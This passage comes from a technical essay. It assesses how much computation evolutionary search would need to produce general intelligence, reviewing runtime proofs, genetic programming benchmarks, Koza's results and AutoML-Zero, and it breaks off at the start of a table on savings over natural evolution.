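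In Needle, one string scores and all the others get zero, so the algorithm wanders at random and takes about 1.58 × 2^n steps, according to *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020). Other algorithms can't do much better if they rely only on scores. *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* shows that they need at least (2^n + 1)/2 evaluations on average, which is the average for trying the strings one after another without repeats.

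| Length of the string | OneMax | LeadingOnes | Needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 1,100 | 8,500 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 1,000 bits | 17,000 | 860,000 | 2 × 10^301 |
| 5 × 10^8 bits | 3 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^17 | 10^(1.5 × 10^8) |

The bottom row uses the length of the DNA that selection preserves. If programming a mind were like OneMax, selection would need only 30 billion evaluations to get every bit right. If it were like LeadingOnes and each evaluation took the 6 × 10^23 FLOP of a simulated childhood, the search would use about 10^41 FLOP, which happens to match the evolution anchor. If it were like Needle, the evolution anchor would be enough to find 13 bytes at most.

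Selecting for higher scores can also be worse than ignoring them, because in a "trap" problem improvements lead away from the best string. The only general guarantee for the (1+1) EA is that it finds the best string in at most n^n evaluations on average. For 100 bits that bound is 10^200 evaluations, although only about 10^30 such strings exist.

Yampolskiy quotes an argument that the search space doubles with each extra bit, and that the time to find a solution grows with the space. On OneMax, however, doubling the number of bits only slightly more than doubles the time. He concludes that software is hard to evolve because the space of working programs is very large and made of separate points with no continuous path between them. The strings in OneMax are also separate points in an equally large space, but they are easy to search because almost any string is one small change away from a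 better one. We need to know whether programs have this property too.

### What researchers have proved about genetic programming

Programs are harder to analyze than bit strings because they can grow and changing one instruction can alter everything a program does. McDermott and O'Reilly thought that in most cases it was arguably impossible to guarantee how many evaluations genetic programming needs. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2018) reviews the guarantees that researchers have proved. Most of them apply to a system that keeps one program at a time and uses mutation without crossover.

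The earliest proofs scored programs by the arrangement of their parts, without running them. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Simple Genetic Programming On Two Problems* (2010) proved that one such problem, called ORDER, takes at most time proportional to n² if programs stay reasonably short. For a sorting problem, *Computational Complexity Results for Genetic Programming and the Sorting Problem* (2011) proved a time limit proportional to n³ times the largest size the program reaches.

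Later work evolved programs that take inputs and produce outputs. A simple target is AND, which outputs true only if all n inputs are true. Suppose the programs can use only the inputs and the operation "and", and the test covers all 2^n combinations of input values. Each new input a program includes roughly halves its errors, so the search adds the inputs one by one, as in OneMax, and finishes in time proportional to n log n.

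If the program may also use negated inputs, such as "not x", the same search almost certainly fails to find the answer in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. The search will probably build a program that requires both "x" and "not x". This program always outputs false, so it is wrong only when all the inputs are true. With 30 inputs, it gets all but one of about a billion cases right, but the search gets stuck there because no small change improves the program.

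A better test brings the number of evaluations back down to about n log n, even with negated inputs. Lissovoi and Oliveto describe one with n cases in which exactly one input is false, and n + 1 copies of the case in which all inputs are true. But writing this test requires knowing the target program. Choosing cases at random is easier, but an incorrect program can then pass. With 100 inputs and 1,000 random cases, a program that checks only 15 of the inputs will pass the whole test about 97 per cent of the time, because it makes a mistake only when all 15 are true. Such a program may still be good enough for many purposes.

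Parity is even harder to evolve. If the only operation is "exclusive or", which outputs true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, every program except a correct one gets exactly half of the cases right. Nothing guides the search, so with overwhelming probability it takes more than 2^(cn/log n) steps for some constant c. Langdon and Poli had already compared parity with a needle in a haystack, which fits Stimpson's results on 5 bits. A programmer can compute parity in a few lines with a loop, so a program that is easy to write can still be very hard to evolve.

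One response is to mutate what a program does instead of how it is written. Geometric semantic genetic programming does this, for instance by adding code that overrides the program's output in one case. Some mutation can then always improve an imperfect program, whatever Boolean function is wanted. But a function with n inputs has 2^n cases, and correcting them one at a time takes about n × 2^n steps, which is far too many unless n is small. The search can be fast if programs are tested on a limited number of cases, but Lissovoi and Oliveto report no proof that the resulting programs would work on other cases.

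Changing how the computer represents programs can help more. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming on Max* (Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris, 2026) studies the task of producing the largest possible number from a constant, using only addition and multiplication. The best program starting from 1 adds 1 and 1, then keeps squaring the result. As a tree with 20 levels of operations, this program needs about 2 million parts, because a tree must recalculate each intermediate result wherever it appears, whereas a program that can reuse results needs only 20 operations.

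Without reuse, the search takes time at least proportional to n log n for trees of n parts. Dang and colleagues proved that with reuse it takes at most a constant times (log n)^9. This is much faster for very large n, but not necessarily for smaller programs. Ignoring constants, (log n)^9 is less than n log n only when the tree has more than about 10^13 parts. The search with reuse may be much faster than this upper limit, though. If the connections between operations are right from the start, it takes only about D log D steps, where D is the number of levels. From one especially awkward starting point, the number of steps is at least proportional to D^4.

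Reuse could matter a lot for intelligence, because brains contain many repeated structures that a compact set of genes can describe. But these proofs cover tiny, specialised tasks. Lissovoi and Oliveto list analysing systems with enough operations to express every Boolean function as an open problem, and even those systems would have no loops or memory.

### Valiant's definition of evolvable

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant tried to describe in general what evolution can achieve. He treats an organism as a function that responds to its circumstances, and assumes that each situation has an ideal response. An organism's fitness is how closely its responses match the ideal ones on average. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection picks a better one if there is one, or otherwise one that does about as well. A class of functions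 is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any ideal function in the class within a polynomial number of generations, with polynomial population sizes and amounts of experience.

Valiant proved that functions like AND, without negated inputs, are evolvable if all combinations of inputs are equally common. He also showed that parity functions are not evolvable, although ordinary learning algorithms can learn them from examples. Those algorithms can use individual examples to solve equations, which selection can't do because it depends only on each organism's overall score. Evolution is therefore strictly weaker than learning in Valiant's framework.

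No one has proved whether general intelligence is evolvable in Valiant's sense. His model assumes a fixed ideal that evolution approaches, and it is not obvious what that would be for an animal whose rivals keep changing. A proof that intelligence is evolvable wouldn't settle the running time, since n^10 is polynomial but equals 10^60 when n is a million. His result on parity suggests that it is better for the program to learn some abilities during its life than for selection to build them in.

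### How much can selection learn in one generation?

Another approach is to ignore the landscape and estimate how quickly selection can add information under ideal conditions. The geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early estimate in 1961. He counted the spread of a useful gene from a fraction p of the population to everyone as a gain of log₂(1/p) bits, or about 20 bits for a gene that one individual in a million had at the start. For the gene to spread, individuals without it must leave fewer offspring, and a species can sustain only so many such losses. Kimura arrived at about 0.29 bits per generation, or some 10^8 bits over the 500 million years since the Cambrian.

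Worden's limit is similar. He argued that a species can gain at most a few bits per generation, and that the brain's share is a fraction of a bit. From this he calculated that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by at most 5 kilobytes of genetic design information. That is 40,000 bits, or about 0.13 bits per generation if our lineage split from theirs 300,000 generations ago.

David MacKay's model explains why sex can raise the limit. Each genome has G bits, and its fitness is the number of correct bits, as in OneMax. The less fit half of the offspring die in every generation. Without recombination, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, each child gets a random mixture of its parents' bits, so the children's fitness varies by around √G. Selection raises the average by a fraction of this variation, and the next round of mixing restores most of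 the variation. The population can therefore gain up to about √G bits per generation if it is large enough to preserve its variety.

The table shows three program lengths divided by these rates. The last column is accurate only to within about a factor of two, because the gain slows as the population approaches perfection.

| Program length | At Kimura's 0.29 bits | At 1 bit, no recombination | At √G bits, with recombination |
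|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^5 bits (Worden's figure for the brain) | 2.8 million generations | 800,000 generations | About 900 generations |
| 5 × 10^8 bits (DNA that selection preserves) | 1.7 billion | 500 million | About 22,000 |
| 10^9 bits (Turing's guess) | 3.4 billion | 1 billion | About 32,000 |

Generations must run one after another, so these numbers also affect the minimum running time. But the fast rate depends on each bit contributing to fitness independently. When a gene is useful only alongside several others, recombination can break up good combinations as easily as it makes them, and it would not help at all on Needle.

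A programmer could select more harshly than nature does. Keeping only the best candidate in a thousand can provide about 10 bits per generation, and keeping the best in a million about 20. Each additional bit requires twice as many candidates. Keeping one candidate in 2^L would supply a whole L-bit program in a single generation, but that is equivalent to blind search. Mild selection over many generations uses far fewer evaluations in total, as long as each small improvement raises the score.

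These limits all give the maximum speed of selection. In principle, selection could collect 5 × 10^8 bits in around a billion evaluations, at two candidates per bit. On benchmark problems of that length, the search needs about 53 evaluations per bit for OneMax and about 400 million per bit for LeadingOnes. The difference comes from the wait for a helpful mutation, which the information limits leave out, so the limits are useful mainly for ruling out searches that are too short.

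### Can a search produce something more complex than itself?

In *Proving Darwin* (2012), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin describes metabiology, his theory of evolution in which the organisms are programs that can improve without limit. Each organism calculates a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is also a program, which takes the current organism and outputs a new one. A mutation K bits long occurs with a probability of about 2^-K. The target is the "busy beaver" number BB(N), the largest number that any program of N bits can calculate. BB(N) grows faster than any function that a computer can calculate.

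Yampolskiy quotes Chaitin as saying that random changes would reach BB(N) in a time exponential in N, which amounts to exhaustive search. But Chaitin also proved that if each mutation can build on the organism that earlier mutations produced, evolution reaches BB(N) after between N² and N³ mutations. The best possible sequence of mutations would take about N.

Nobody could run this search. Some mutated programs never stop, and Chaitin assumes an oracle that identifies them. Turing proved that no computer can do this in general. Chaitin's mutations can also rewrite an entire organism at once, which is far more powerful than changing a few instructions. Metabiology proves that cumulative selection can beat exhaustive search even in an infinite space of programs, but it gives no running time for a real computer.

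Yampolskiy also quotes an argument that seems to limit what genetic programming can produce. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a genetic programming system gets its random numbers from a formula, the whole run follows from the system's code, its test data and the seed, which is the number that starts the formula. An evolved program's Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't be much greater than the combined length of those three, plus the few bits needed to identify the program among the run's candidates.

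This is correct, but it is a weak restriction. Picking out one candidate from 10^31 takes only 103 bits, so if the simplest intelligent program needs 8 × 10^5 bits, a search with a short seed and very simple code and tests could not reach it. The designer can supply a 100-kilobyte seed instead, or use a physical source of randomness, which removes the limit. Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of ability, because a long string of coin tosses has about the maximum possible for its length and does nothing useful, while a short program can do a great deal with a simple rule.

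The limit on the output's complexity doesn't mean that larger populations or longer runs must eventually stop producing new solutions. That further conclusion in the quoted argument depends on new solutions pushing the complexity past the limit, which they don't have to do. A program a few hundred bits long can count through every string in order, and given unlimited time and memory it would print every possible program, including any intelligent ones. Choosing the intelligent ones would still require a test, and reaching them would take as long as any other exhaustive search.

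A real computer has finite memory, so its random number generator eventually repeats. A generator with a 64-bit state repeats after at most 1.8 × 10^19 numbers, which is too few for a search with 10^31 evaluations. A generator with a larger state solves this problem. The Mersenne Twister, which is in common use, has a state of 19,937 bits.

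## What has program evolution achieved per unit of computation?

Proofs about running time cover only very small tasks, so evidence about larger ones has to come from searches people have run. The best record of how results relate to computing power comes from John Koza, who established genetic programming as a field in the early 1990s. His *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010) lists 76 results that match human work by at least one of eight criteria, such as duplicating a patented invention, deserving publication in its own right, or performing competitively in a contest against people.

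### Koza's five machines

Koza's group produced 28 of these results between 1987 and 2002, on five computers. The table gives the computers' speeds in clock cycles. A processor of that period did very roughly one simple operation per cycle.

| Machine | Years | Cycles per day | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results | Most advanced results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 2 × 10^12 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
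| 64-node transputer machine | 1994–1997 | 2 × 10^13 | 9 | 2 | Analysis of simple discrete data |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 4 × 10^14 | 204 | 12 | Inventions patented in the 20th century |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 3 × 10^15 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits complete with physical layout |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 3 × 10^16 | 13,900 | 12 | Inventions patented in the 21st century |

The group gained roughly another factor of nine by running the largest machine for 28.8 days on one problem instead of the usual 3.4, for a total increase of about 130,000-fold. The long runs produced two inventions in control engineering, the design of devices that keep something like a temperature or a speed steady. One was a set of rules for tuning a standard type of controller, and the other was three controllers of a different type. Both beat widely used methods, and the group received a US patent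 for them.

The searches found new designs as well as known ones. Koza's group evolved circuits that did the same jobs as six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, and only one of the evolved circuits infringed the patent. The other five either used the same principle in a different structure or worked in a new way. Koza thinks this happened because an engineering problem usually has many solutions and the patent holder has found just one.

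A rate of progress is hard to derive from this record. The kinds of result in the last column can be ranked, but nobody can say how many times harder a circuit from 2001 is than one from 1925. The number of results didn't rise steadily either. The Pentium machine was 68 times as fast as the Parsytec but produced the same number. The group also changed its methods. Koza claims only a broad correlation, and warns that a cycle on one machine can do much more work than a cycle on another.

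Evolving each of the six recent circuits took about 80 hours, or 10^17 cycles. An Nvidia A100, at its peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, does that many operations in less than six minutes. This comparison overstates the A100's speed on this task, because its peak applies to neural-network arithmetic and most of Koza's computing time went into simulating the candidate designs. But 100 ordinary processors, each doing 10^10 operations per second, would finish in a little over a day.

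Koza expected computing power to double every 18 months, so that the same run would take 48 minutes after ten years and less than a minute after twenty. He predicted that this would lead to increasingly complex results. Computers did get faster, but genetic programming researchers are still evolving short programs.

The kind of problem Koza solved is part of the explanation. He says the method does well where an approximate solution is acceptable, small improvements are valuable and a good simulator exists. Circuit design meets all three conditions. A filter that blocks most of the unwanted frequencies is better than one that blocks a few, and changing one component slightly usually changes the output slightly. Approximate solutions are less acceptable in most software. For example, a payroll program is of little use if it pays some employees the wrong amount.

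### Has anyone evolved real software?

In 2018, Yampolskiy reviewed the most celebrated results and concluded that all of them were optimisations of some design and none was new software. From this he argued that nobody had evolved from scratch a program that would take an experienced programmer an hour to write. He suspects that most of the field's improvements come from using more computing power to search more of the space, much as random search would.

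Yampolskiy's main example of exaggeration is AI Programmer, the system that printed "hi" followed by stray characters. Its designers claimed to have generated complete software programs. It took 5,700 generations to evolve the program that prints "hi" and 6,057,200 to evolve one that prints "I love all humans". Yampolskiy says "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a reasonable title for the work.

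The increase in generations is too small for brute force, however. The 17-character sentence took about 1,060 times as many generations as the two-character "hi". Guessing at random from 26 letters and a space would have multiplied the work by 27^15, or about 3 × 10^21, for the extra 15 characters. The system must have been getting credit for partly correct output. That makes it a real evolutionary search but a poor test of programming, because the designers had to know the whole sentence in advance to score a partial match.

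Yampolskiy is also unfair when he compares the whole field to random search. In Stimpson's hardest sorting task, selection needed about 1/35 as many programs as random sampling. But many genetic programming researchers share his complaint about toy problems. Respondents to a survey he quotes called for retiring old, easy benchmarks and said that results on toy problems can be misleading.

He considers six explanations for the failure:

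- Thousands of programmers may all have implemented evolution incorrectly, which he thinks very unlikely.
- The algorithms may leave out something essential. He replies that anyone who knows what it is should add it and show that it works.
- The simulated environments may be too simple, which he rejects.
- Computers may be too slow.
- Software may be unsuited to evolution, because no path of gradual improvements leads to a working program.
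- The Darwinian theory itself may be wrong or incomplete, which he would accept only after ruling out everything else.

He seems at first to favour slow computers as the explanation. He notes that researchers described artificial neurons in 1943, but artificial neural networks performed badly until about 2010, mostly because they lacked data and computing power. In his conclusion, however, he blames the lack of a gradual path. Faster computers would solve a shortage of computing power but might hardly help if there is no path to follow.

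Yampolskiy also says that if software couldn't be developed through gradual changes, the accepted explanation of the origin of species would have to be wrong, because animals are solutions to problems too. This doesn't follow, because DNA may tolerate small changes much better than computer code does, as a review he quotes argues. Evolution could then produce animals easily and still be bad at writing software in ordinary programming languages.

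### Programs that a beginner could write

For many years nobody could check such claims systematically, because each group chose its own problems. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) collected 29 tasks from an introductory textbook and a set of student exercises, such as finding the smallest of four numbers and translating text into pig Latin. The suite, now called PSB1, became the field's standard test. It later won an award from the main conference on evolutionary computation, and Helmuth and Spector (2026) look back on it in *The 2025 ACM GECCO Impact Award*.

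Each task comes as a list of inputs with the correct outputs. The search uses between 25 and 200 of these examples, depending on the task, and a run succeeds only if its program gets all of them right and passes a separate test, usually of 1,000 or more new examples. Helmuth and Spector recommend limiting each run to a fixed number of program evaluations, so that a new method can't appear better just because it evaluates more programs. They also recommend that researchers decide which types of data a task involves, such as whole numbers or text, and supply every instruction that handles them, rather than only the instructions known to solve the task.

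*Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) rates these tasks at the level of an average beginner. The first tests used PushGP, a system that evolves programs in a language designed for genetic programming. *PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) reports that PushGP solved 22 of the 29 tasks at least once, and that on average 23 runs in 100 succeeded. By 2020 the best results were 25 tasks solved and 42 successful runs in 100. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 54 papers, also found that evolutionary methods could already solve most of the suite.

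Some of the improvements were large. On a task that involves printing a text with a given number of words per line, the success rate rose from 8 to 91 runs in 100, so the expected number of runs per success fell from 12.5 to 1.1. If the number of evaluations per run stayed the same, better methods helped as much on this task as an elevenfold increase in computing power would have.

Lexicase selection is one source of improvement. Ordinary selection favours programs with the lowest total error over all the examples. Lexicase selection puts the examples in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on the first one. It then compares the survivors on the next example, and continues until one program is left or the examples run out. A program that handles one difficult example perfectly can therefore become a parent even if it fails most of the others, and its descendants may combine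 that skill with more common ones.

A version called down-sampled lexicase tests each generation on only a random part of the examples, which leaves computation for more generations. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison on the harder PSB2 suite in which standard lexicase solved 13 tasks and the down-sampled version solved 17. Researchers also changed how programs mutate. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) credits part of PushGP's improvement to a mutation operator that adds and deletes instructions throughout the program. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) questions whether lexicase deserves its reputation.

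PSB2 has 25 tasks from coding websites and university courses. Helmuth and Kelly made it because PSB1 had become too easy. They left out any problem that PushGP solved in more than 60 per cent of runs, and some that seemed too difficult, so the success rates partly reflect how they chose the tasks. PushGP initially solved 13 of the 25, with an average of 10 successful runs in 100.

The newest results come from Hernandez and colleagues, who ran PushGP 100 times on each of 25 tasks. Each run had a population of 1,000 and lasted up to 1,200 generations, so it tested at most 1.2 million programs. Down-sampling cut the number of examples each program ran on from 200 to 50, so a run needed at most 60 million program executions. PushGP solved 17 of the tasks, and about 18 per cent of all runs succeeded. The table lists 1.2 million divided by the success rate as an estimate of how many programs PushGP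 has to test, on average, for each success. The estimates are somewhat high because a successful run can stop early.

| Task | Successes in 100 runs | Programs tested per success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace multiples of 3 and 5 with "Fizz" and "Buzz" | 82 | 1.5 million |
| Find the middle character of a text | 75 | 1.6 million |
| Make an amount of money from the fewest coins | 17 | 7 million |
| Find the greatest common divisor of two numbers | 14 | 9 million |
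| Turn "camel-case" into "camelCase" | 1 | About 120 million |
| Reverse every word of five or more letters | 0 | Probably more than 40 million |

An experienced programmer could do any of these tasks in minutes. The estimate of 120 million is very rough, since it depends on a single success. The researchers also could not save much computation by testing each program on fewer examples. When Hernandez and colleagues supplied 50 examples instead of 200, PushGP solved 14 tasks instead of 17.

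These searches are small by Koza's standards. Even if each execution took a million operations, a full run would need 6 × 10^13 operations, less than a thousandth of what Koza's group used to evolve one circuit. All 2,500 runs together would use about 1.5 × 10^17, roughly as many as one of the circuit runs around 2002. So results didn't keep up with hardware partly because researchers working on these benchmarks didn't use the extra hardware to run bigger searches.

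Hernandez and colleagues compared PushGP with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o solved 15 tasks when it received only the examples and 18 when it also received a written description. But training such models takes an enormous amount of computation. Hernandez and colleagues cite about 10^23 operations for GPT-3, over a billion times the generous estimate for one PushGP run. They recommend giving both methods equal resources but leave that experiment for later. Nobody knows how PushGP would do with a billion times more computation. If most runs on a task get permanently stuck, repeating them would help much less than the increase suggests.

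### Why longer programs are harder

The tasks in these benchmarks need short programs. Researchers have identified several reasons why evolution has trouble with longer ones.

Programs tend to grow during a run without getting better, which researchers call bloat. One common explanation is that instructions with no effect protect a program's offspring, because a random change to one of them does no harm. But a bloated program can take longer to test, and more of its mutations have no effect. Extra length can slow evolution even when it makes working programs more common. When Stimpson lengthened his sorting programs from 6 statements to 20, working programs became more than twice as common among random ones, but evolution took about 50 per cent more generations to find one.

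Computer code is also fragile. In one of Stimpson's instruction sets, a loop takes five statements, and a program needs loops to sort a whole list. The set also has an instruction that compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, which usually improves the score slightly by itself. A mutation could put this instruction in the middle of a nearly complete loop, breaking the loop but raising the score. When Stimpson replaced the instruction with separate ones for comparing and swapping, working programs became about 80 times rarer. Yet evolution took only 16 per cent longer with two variables, and with ten it took about half as long. He suggests that the misleading reward from the combined instruction may explain this.

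Crossover often breaks programs, because code that is useful in one program can be useless or harmful in another. In one program, the instruction "add 1 to variable 3" might count words, while in another it might overwrite the length of a list. Koza and Poli's standard recipe relies mainly on crossover, but Hernandez and colleagues used none, and they chose the settings that had given the best results on the benchmarks. Crossover helps most when each part of a design contributes independently to fitness, so its absence from one of the best systems suggests that the parts of a program rarely contribute independently.

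Loops and memory make the problem worse. A small change inside a loop takes effect each time the loop repeats, and a change to stored data affects every later instruction that reads it. The programmer also has to cut off programs that never stop, so Stimpson ended a test once a program had executed ten times as many statements as a simple sorting method needs. A review quoted by Yampolskiy found that most genetic programming papers evolve only logical or arithmetic formulas, and that evolved programs in the literature had loops nested at most two deep.

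Stimpson showed how badly interactions between parts of an answer can hinder evolution, using a problem with only 49 possible answers, two of them correct. Each answer was a pair of whole numbers, and the score depended on their average and the difference between them. Improving a fairly good answer often required changing both numbers at once, but each mutation changed only one. Evolution failed about a third of the time. One run was still stuck after 100 million generations, although trying the answers in random order would have found a correct one in about 17 attempts on average.

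Genetic programming scaled better on problems with smooth scores, even when the parts interacted. Stimpson concludes that it scales very well when the solution is like a set of numbers and the score changes smoothly with them, but badly when the solution is like a program. This fits Koza's success with circuits, where much of the work is choosing component values.

He also estimated how quickly the work grows with program length. He assumed a language with ten possible statements, in which the number of working programs of a given length is the square root of the number of all programs of that length. Applying his 1/√D rule to the share of programs that work gives the following.

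| Statements needed | Possible programs | Working programs | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10^20 | 10^10 | 10^5 |
| 40 | 10^40 | 10^20 | 10^10 |
| 80 | 10^80 | 10^40 | 10^20 |
| 160 | 10^160 | 10^80 | 10^40 |

A competent programmer could write 160 statements in a day or two, but searching for a program that long would be hopeless on any hardware. If work grows like this with program length, the 130,000-fold increase in Koza's computing power makes the longest feasible program only about 20 statements longer.

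The weak point is the square-root assumption. Stimpson based it on three-statement sorting programs with varying numbers of variables, not on programs of different lengths. The 1/√D rule also comes from small tasks. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that selection can't reward parts of a long program separately. Suppose the 160 statements form eight independent parts of 20 statements and the test scores each part. In Stimpson's experiments on problems of this kind, the number of generations grew roughly as n ln n, where n is the number of parts. Eight parts would then need a few million generations instead of 10^40. Real software probably falls between these two cases, since programmers divide it into modules, but a module often does nothing measurable until others work too.

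### Evolving programs that learn

A search could avoid long programs by looking for a short program that learns. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried this at Google in *AutoML-Zero*, aiming to evolve complete machine-learning algorithms from elementary mathematics without giving the search neural networks or any other existing learning method.

Each candidate has three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict takes an example and produces an answer, and Learn is given the correct answer and can change the memory. The memory holds single numbers, lists of numbers and grids of numbers. The full set of 65 operations includes adding, multiplying and taking a sine. The researchers chose operations that students typically learn by the end of high school and deliberately left out derivatives, which are central to how people train neural networks.

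To evaluate a candidate, the computer runs Setup once and then alternates Predict and Learn over a set of training examples. It then runs Predict alone on new examples and measures the errors. Most tasks involved telling two kinds of object, such as cats and dogs, apart in tiny photographs. To make testing faster, the researchers compressed each photograph to between 8 and 256 numbers.

The population starts with empty programs. At each step the computer picks a few candidates at random, usually ten, and copies the best one. It usually mutates the copy by adding or removing an instruction, changing one part of an instruction, or replacing all the instructions in one of the three parts. The new candidate then replaces the oldest one in the population, however good the oldest one is.

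In the largest experiments, 10,000 processes ran in parallel, each on one ordinary processor core. Runs generally lasted five days, and each core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second, so one experiment covered around 10^13 candidates. If each core did 10^10 operations per second, an experiment used about 4 × 10^19 operations, 400 times as many as one of Koza's circuit runs.

Two shortcuts made these speeds possible. The computer first ran each candidate on a few examples and compared its answers with those of earlier candidates. If the answers matched, it reused the earlier score, which made the search four times as fast. It also stopped testing unpromising candidates early, which sped up the search by a further factor of five.

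Good algorithms are extremely rare in this space. Even when the task was to fit a straight line and only the necessary operations were available, about one random candidate in 10^7 did better than a standard method. For some simple learning tasks, only one candidate in 10^12 was good. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the straight-line task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

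Real and colleagues then generated data with a small neural network and used evolution to search for a program that could reproduce the data. When the data came from one network, the winning program contained that network's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. When the data came from many networks with different weights, memorising one set no longer worked. Evolution then produced a 14-instruction program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each weight contributed to an error. For this experiment, the researchers supplied only operations used in such networks and fixed the length of each part of the program in advance.

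The more open search used real photographs and nearly all the operations. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved algorithm did better than a simple, hand-designed two-layer neural network. After tuning, the best evolved algorithm classified 84.1 per cent of full-size test images correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for the two-layer network. It also did better on three other sets of images. The search had rediscovered several techniques that researchers use, including adding noise to the inputs and combining the weights from different stages of training.

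The designers still supplied a good deal. They divided learning into three parts, wrote the loops that go through the examples, and provided operations that multiply whole grids of numbers in one step. After the search, they also tuned the numerical constants in the best algorithm, and sometimes had to rewrite a line by hand before tuning. Evolved programs could not contain loops of their own, so the search had to discover every layer of a deeper network separately. The programs also could not represent convolution, which is essential to many image classifiers. Crossover didn't help in early trials, just as it hadn't in the benchmark work.

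In 2023 Stephen Kelly and colleagues extended the approach by evolving control programs from scratch for a simulated four-legged robot. The programs kept the robot from falling when a leg stopped working. That same year Xiangning Chen and colleagues used a related search to discover Lion, a method for training neural networks, but they started from a method that people had designed. Much recent work uses language models to propose changes to programs, so it doesn't count as evolution from scratch.

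AutoML-Zero is the strongest challenge to Yampolskiy's claim. A machine-learning engineer could write a two-layer network in minutes, but a programmer who had never seen one would probably need far more than an hour to invent it. Yampolskiy doesn't specify which of them to time. For ordinary software, his claim still appears to hold in 2026, because the benchmark programs that evolution can produce from scratch are far too short to pass his test.

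### Can these results be extended to general intelligence?

We can try extrapolating from AutoML-Zero. It takes about 6 bits to choose one of 65 operations. If an instruction also uses three memory addresses of 3 bits each, it takes 15 bits, and 14 instructions take about 210. Worden's estimate for the brain, 8 × 10^5 bits, is about 3,800 times as much. Suppose that a search needs 10^13 evaluations to find a 210-bit learning algorithm, and that an intelligent learner needs as many bits as Worden's estimate. The number of evaluations needed to find the intelligent learner then depends on how that number grows with program length.

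| If the number of evaluations grows | Evaluations for 8 × 10^5 bits |
|---|---|
| With the square of the length | 10^20 |
| With the cube of the length | 5 × 10^23 |
| Exponentially | About 10^50,000 |

We can't tell from the experiments which row to use. The work needed to evolve a sentence grew slightly faster than the cube of its length, but the test gave credit for partly correct text. Stimpson's extrapolation for programs is exponential, but it assumes that a program's parts aren't rewarded separately. Both patterns come from tasks thousands of times smaller than the target, and nobody has a test for general intelligence that would show which pattern its evolution would follow.

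It is just as uncertain how much computation each evaluation would need. AutoML-Zero used about 10^6 to 5 × 10^6 operations per candidate, whereas simulating a human childhood would take 6 × 10^23. For 10^20 evaluations, tests like AutoML-Zero's would take at most about 5 × 10^26 operations, but giving every candidate a childhood would take 6 × 10^43, more than the evolution anchor. No existing experiment shows how good a short test would have to be to pick out candidates that could later become intelligent.

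## How much could designers save compared with natural evolution?

An engineer would not have to repeat everything that evolution did. Natural selection has no goal, and Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which it wasted effort, if the aim is to produce intelligence:

- Much of the selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, which keep evolving ways around it.
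- Intelligence has costs. A bigger brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before its learning pays off. Selection can therefore favour less intelligent animals.
- Evolution keeps producing mutations that have reliably killed their carriers in the past. It also makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
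- Populations get stuck on designs that no small change improves. An engineer could notice this and make the search explore more widely, or set tests that get harder gradually.
- Life had to invent the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, whereas computers run on electricity.

Shulman and Bostrom say it is difficult to estimate even roughly how much an engineer could save by avoiding all this. For all they know, it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

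### What each kind of waste is worth

Some of these savings can be estimated separately, and several are small. Skipping metabolism does not reduce Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP, which covers only the activity of nervous systems. Screening out lethal mutations would also save little, because many of them kill an embryo before it has a working brain and so add little to the total. Even if half of all neural computation took place in animals with a fatal defect, removing those animals would only halve the total.

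Selection for other traits probably matters more. Worden estimates that the brain gets only part of the genetic information that selection adds in each generation. A test that rewarded only cognition might save one order of magnitude if the brain's share was a tenth, or three if it was a thousandth.

Engineers can already use similarities between mutations when a design is a list of numbers. A widely used method called CMA-ES records which changes have tended to improve the score together, and makes more changes like them. The record has an entry for every pair of numbers, so a design with a million numbers would need about 5 × 10^11 entries. This is harder to do with programs, because the effect of changing one instruction depends heavily on the others.

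A potentially larger saving, which Shulman and Bostrom don't list, comes from leaving out animals that were not our ancestors. Suppose that for the past 200 million years our ancestors lived in populations of a million, and that each animal's brain performed 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Cotra's figure for a person. Those populations would have performed about 6 × 10^33 FLOP, seven orders of magnitude less than the anchor's 10^41. But we can identify this lineage only in hindsight. A programmer who simulated a single lineage from the start might pick one that never led to general intelligence, such as the lineage of clams. Other species also shaped our ancestors by eating them, feeding them and competing with them, so some of the 10^41 FLOP went into the environment in which our ancestors were selected.

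The saving from escaping dead ends is the hardest to estimate. If most runs end in one, an engineer who could recognise dead ends early would save nearly all the computation spent on failed runs. That would reduce the correction for luck, which comes on top of the 10^41, but not the 10^41 itself.

### Could the saving be 25 orders of magnitude?

Shulman and Bostrom apply their range of savings to their own estimates, the highest of which is about ten orders of magnitude above Cotra's. The table shows that the amount left after the savings depends heavily on the starting estimate. It also includes a saving of 15 orders of magnitude for comparison.

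| Starting estimate | Less 5 orders | Less 10 | Less 15 | Less 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
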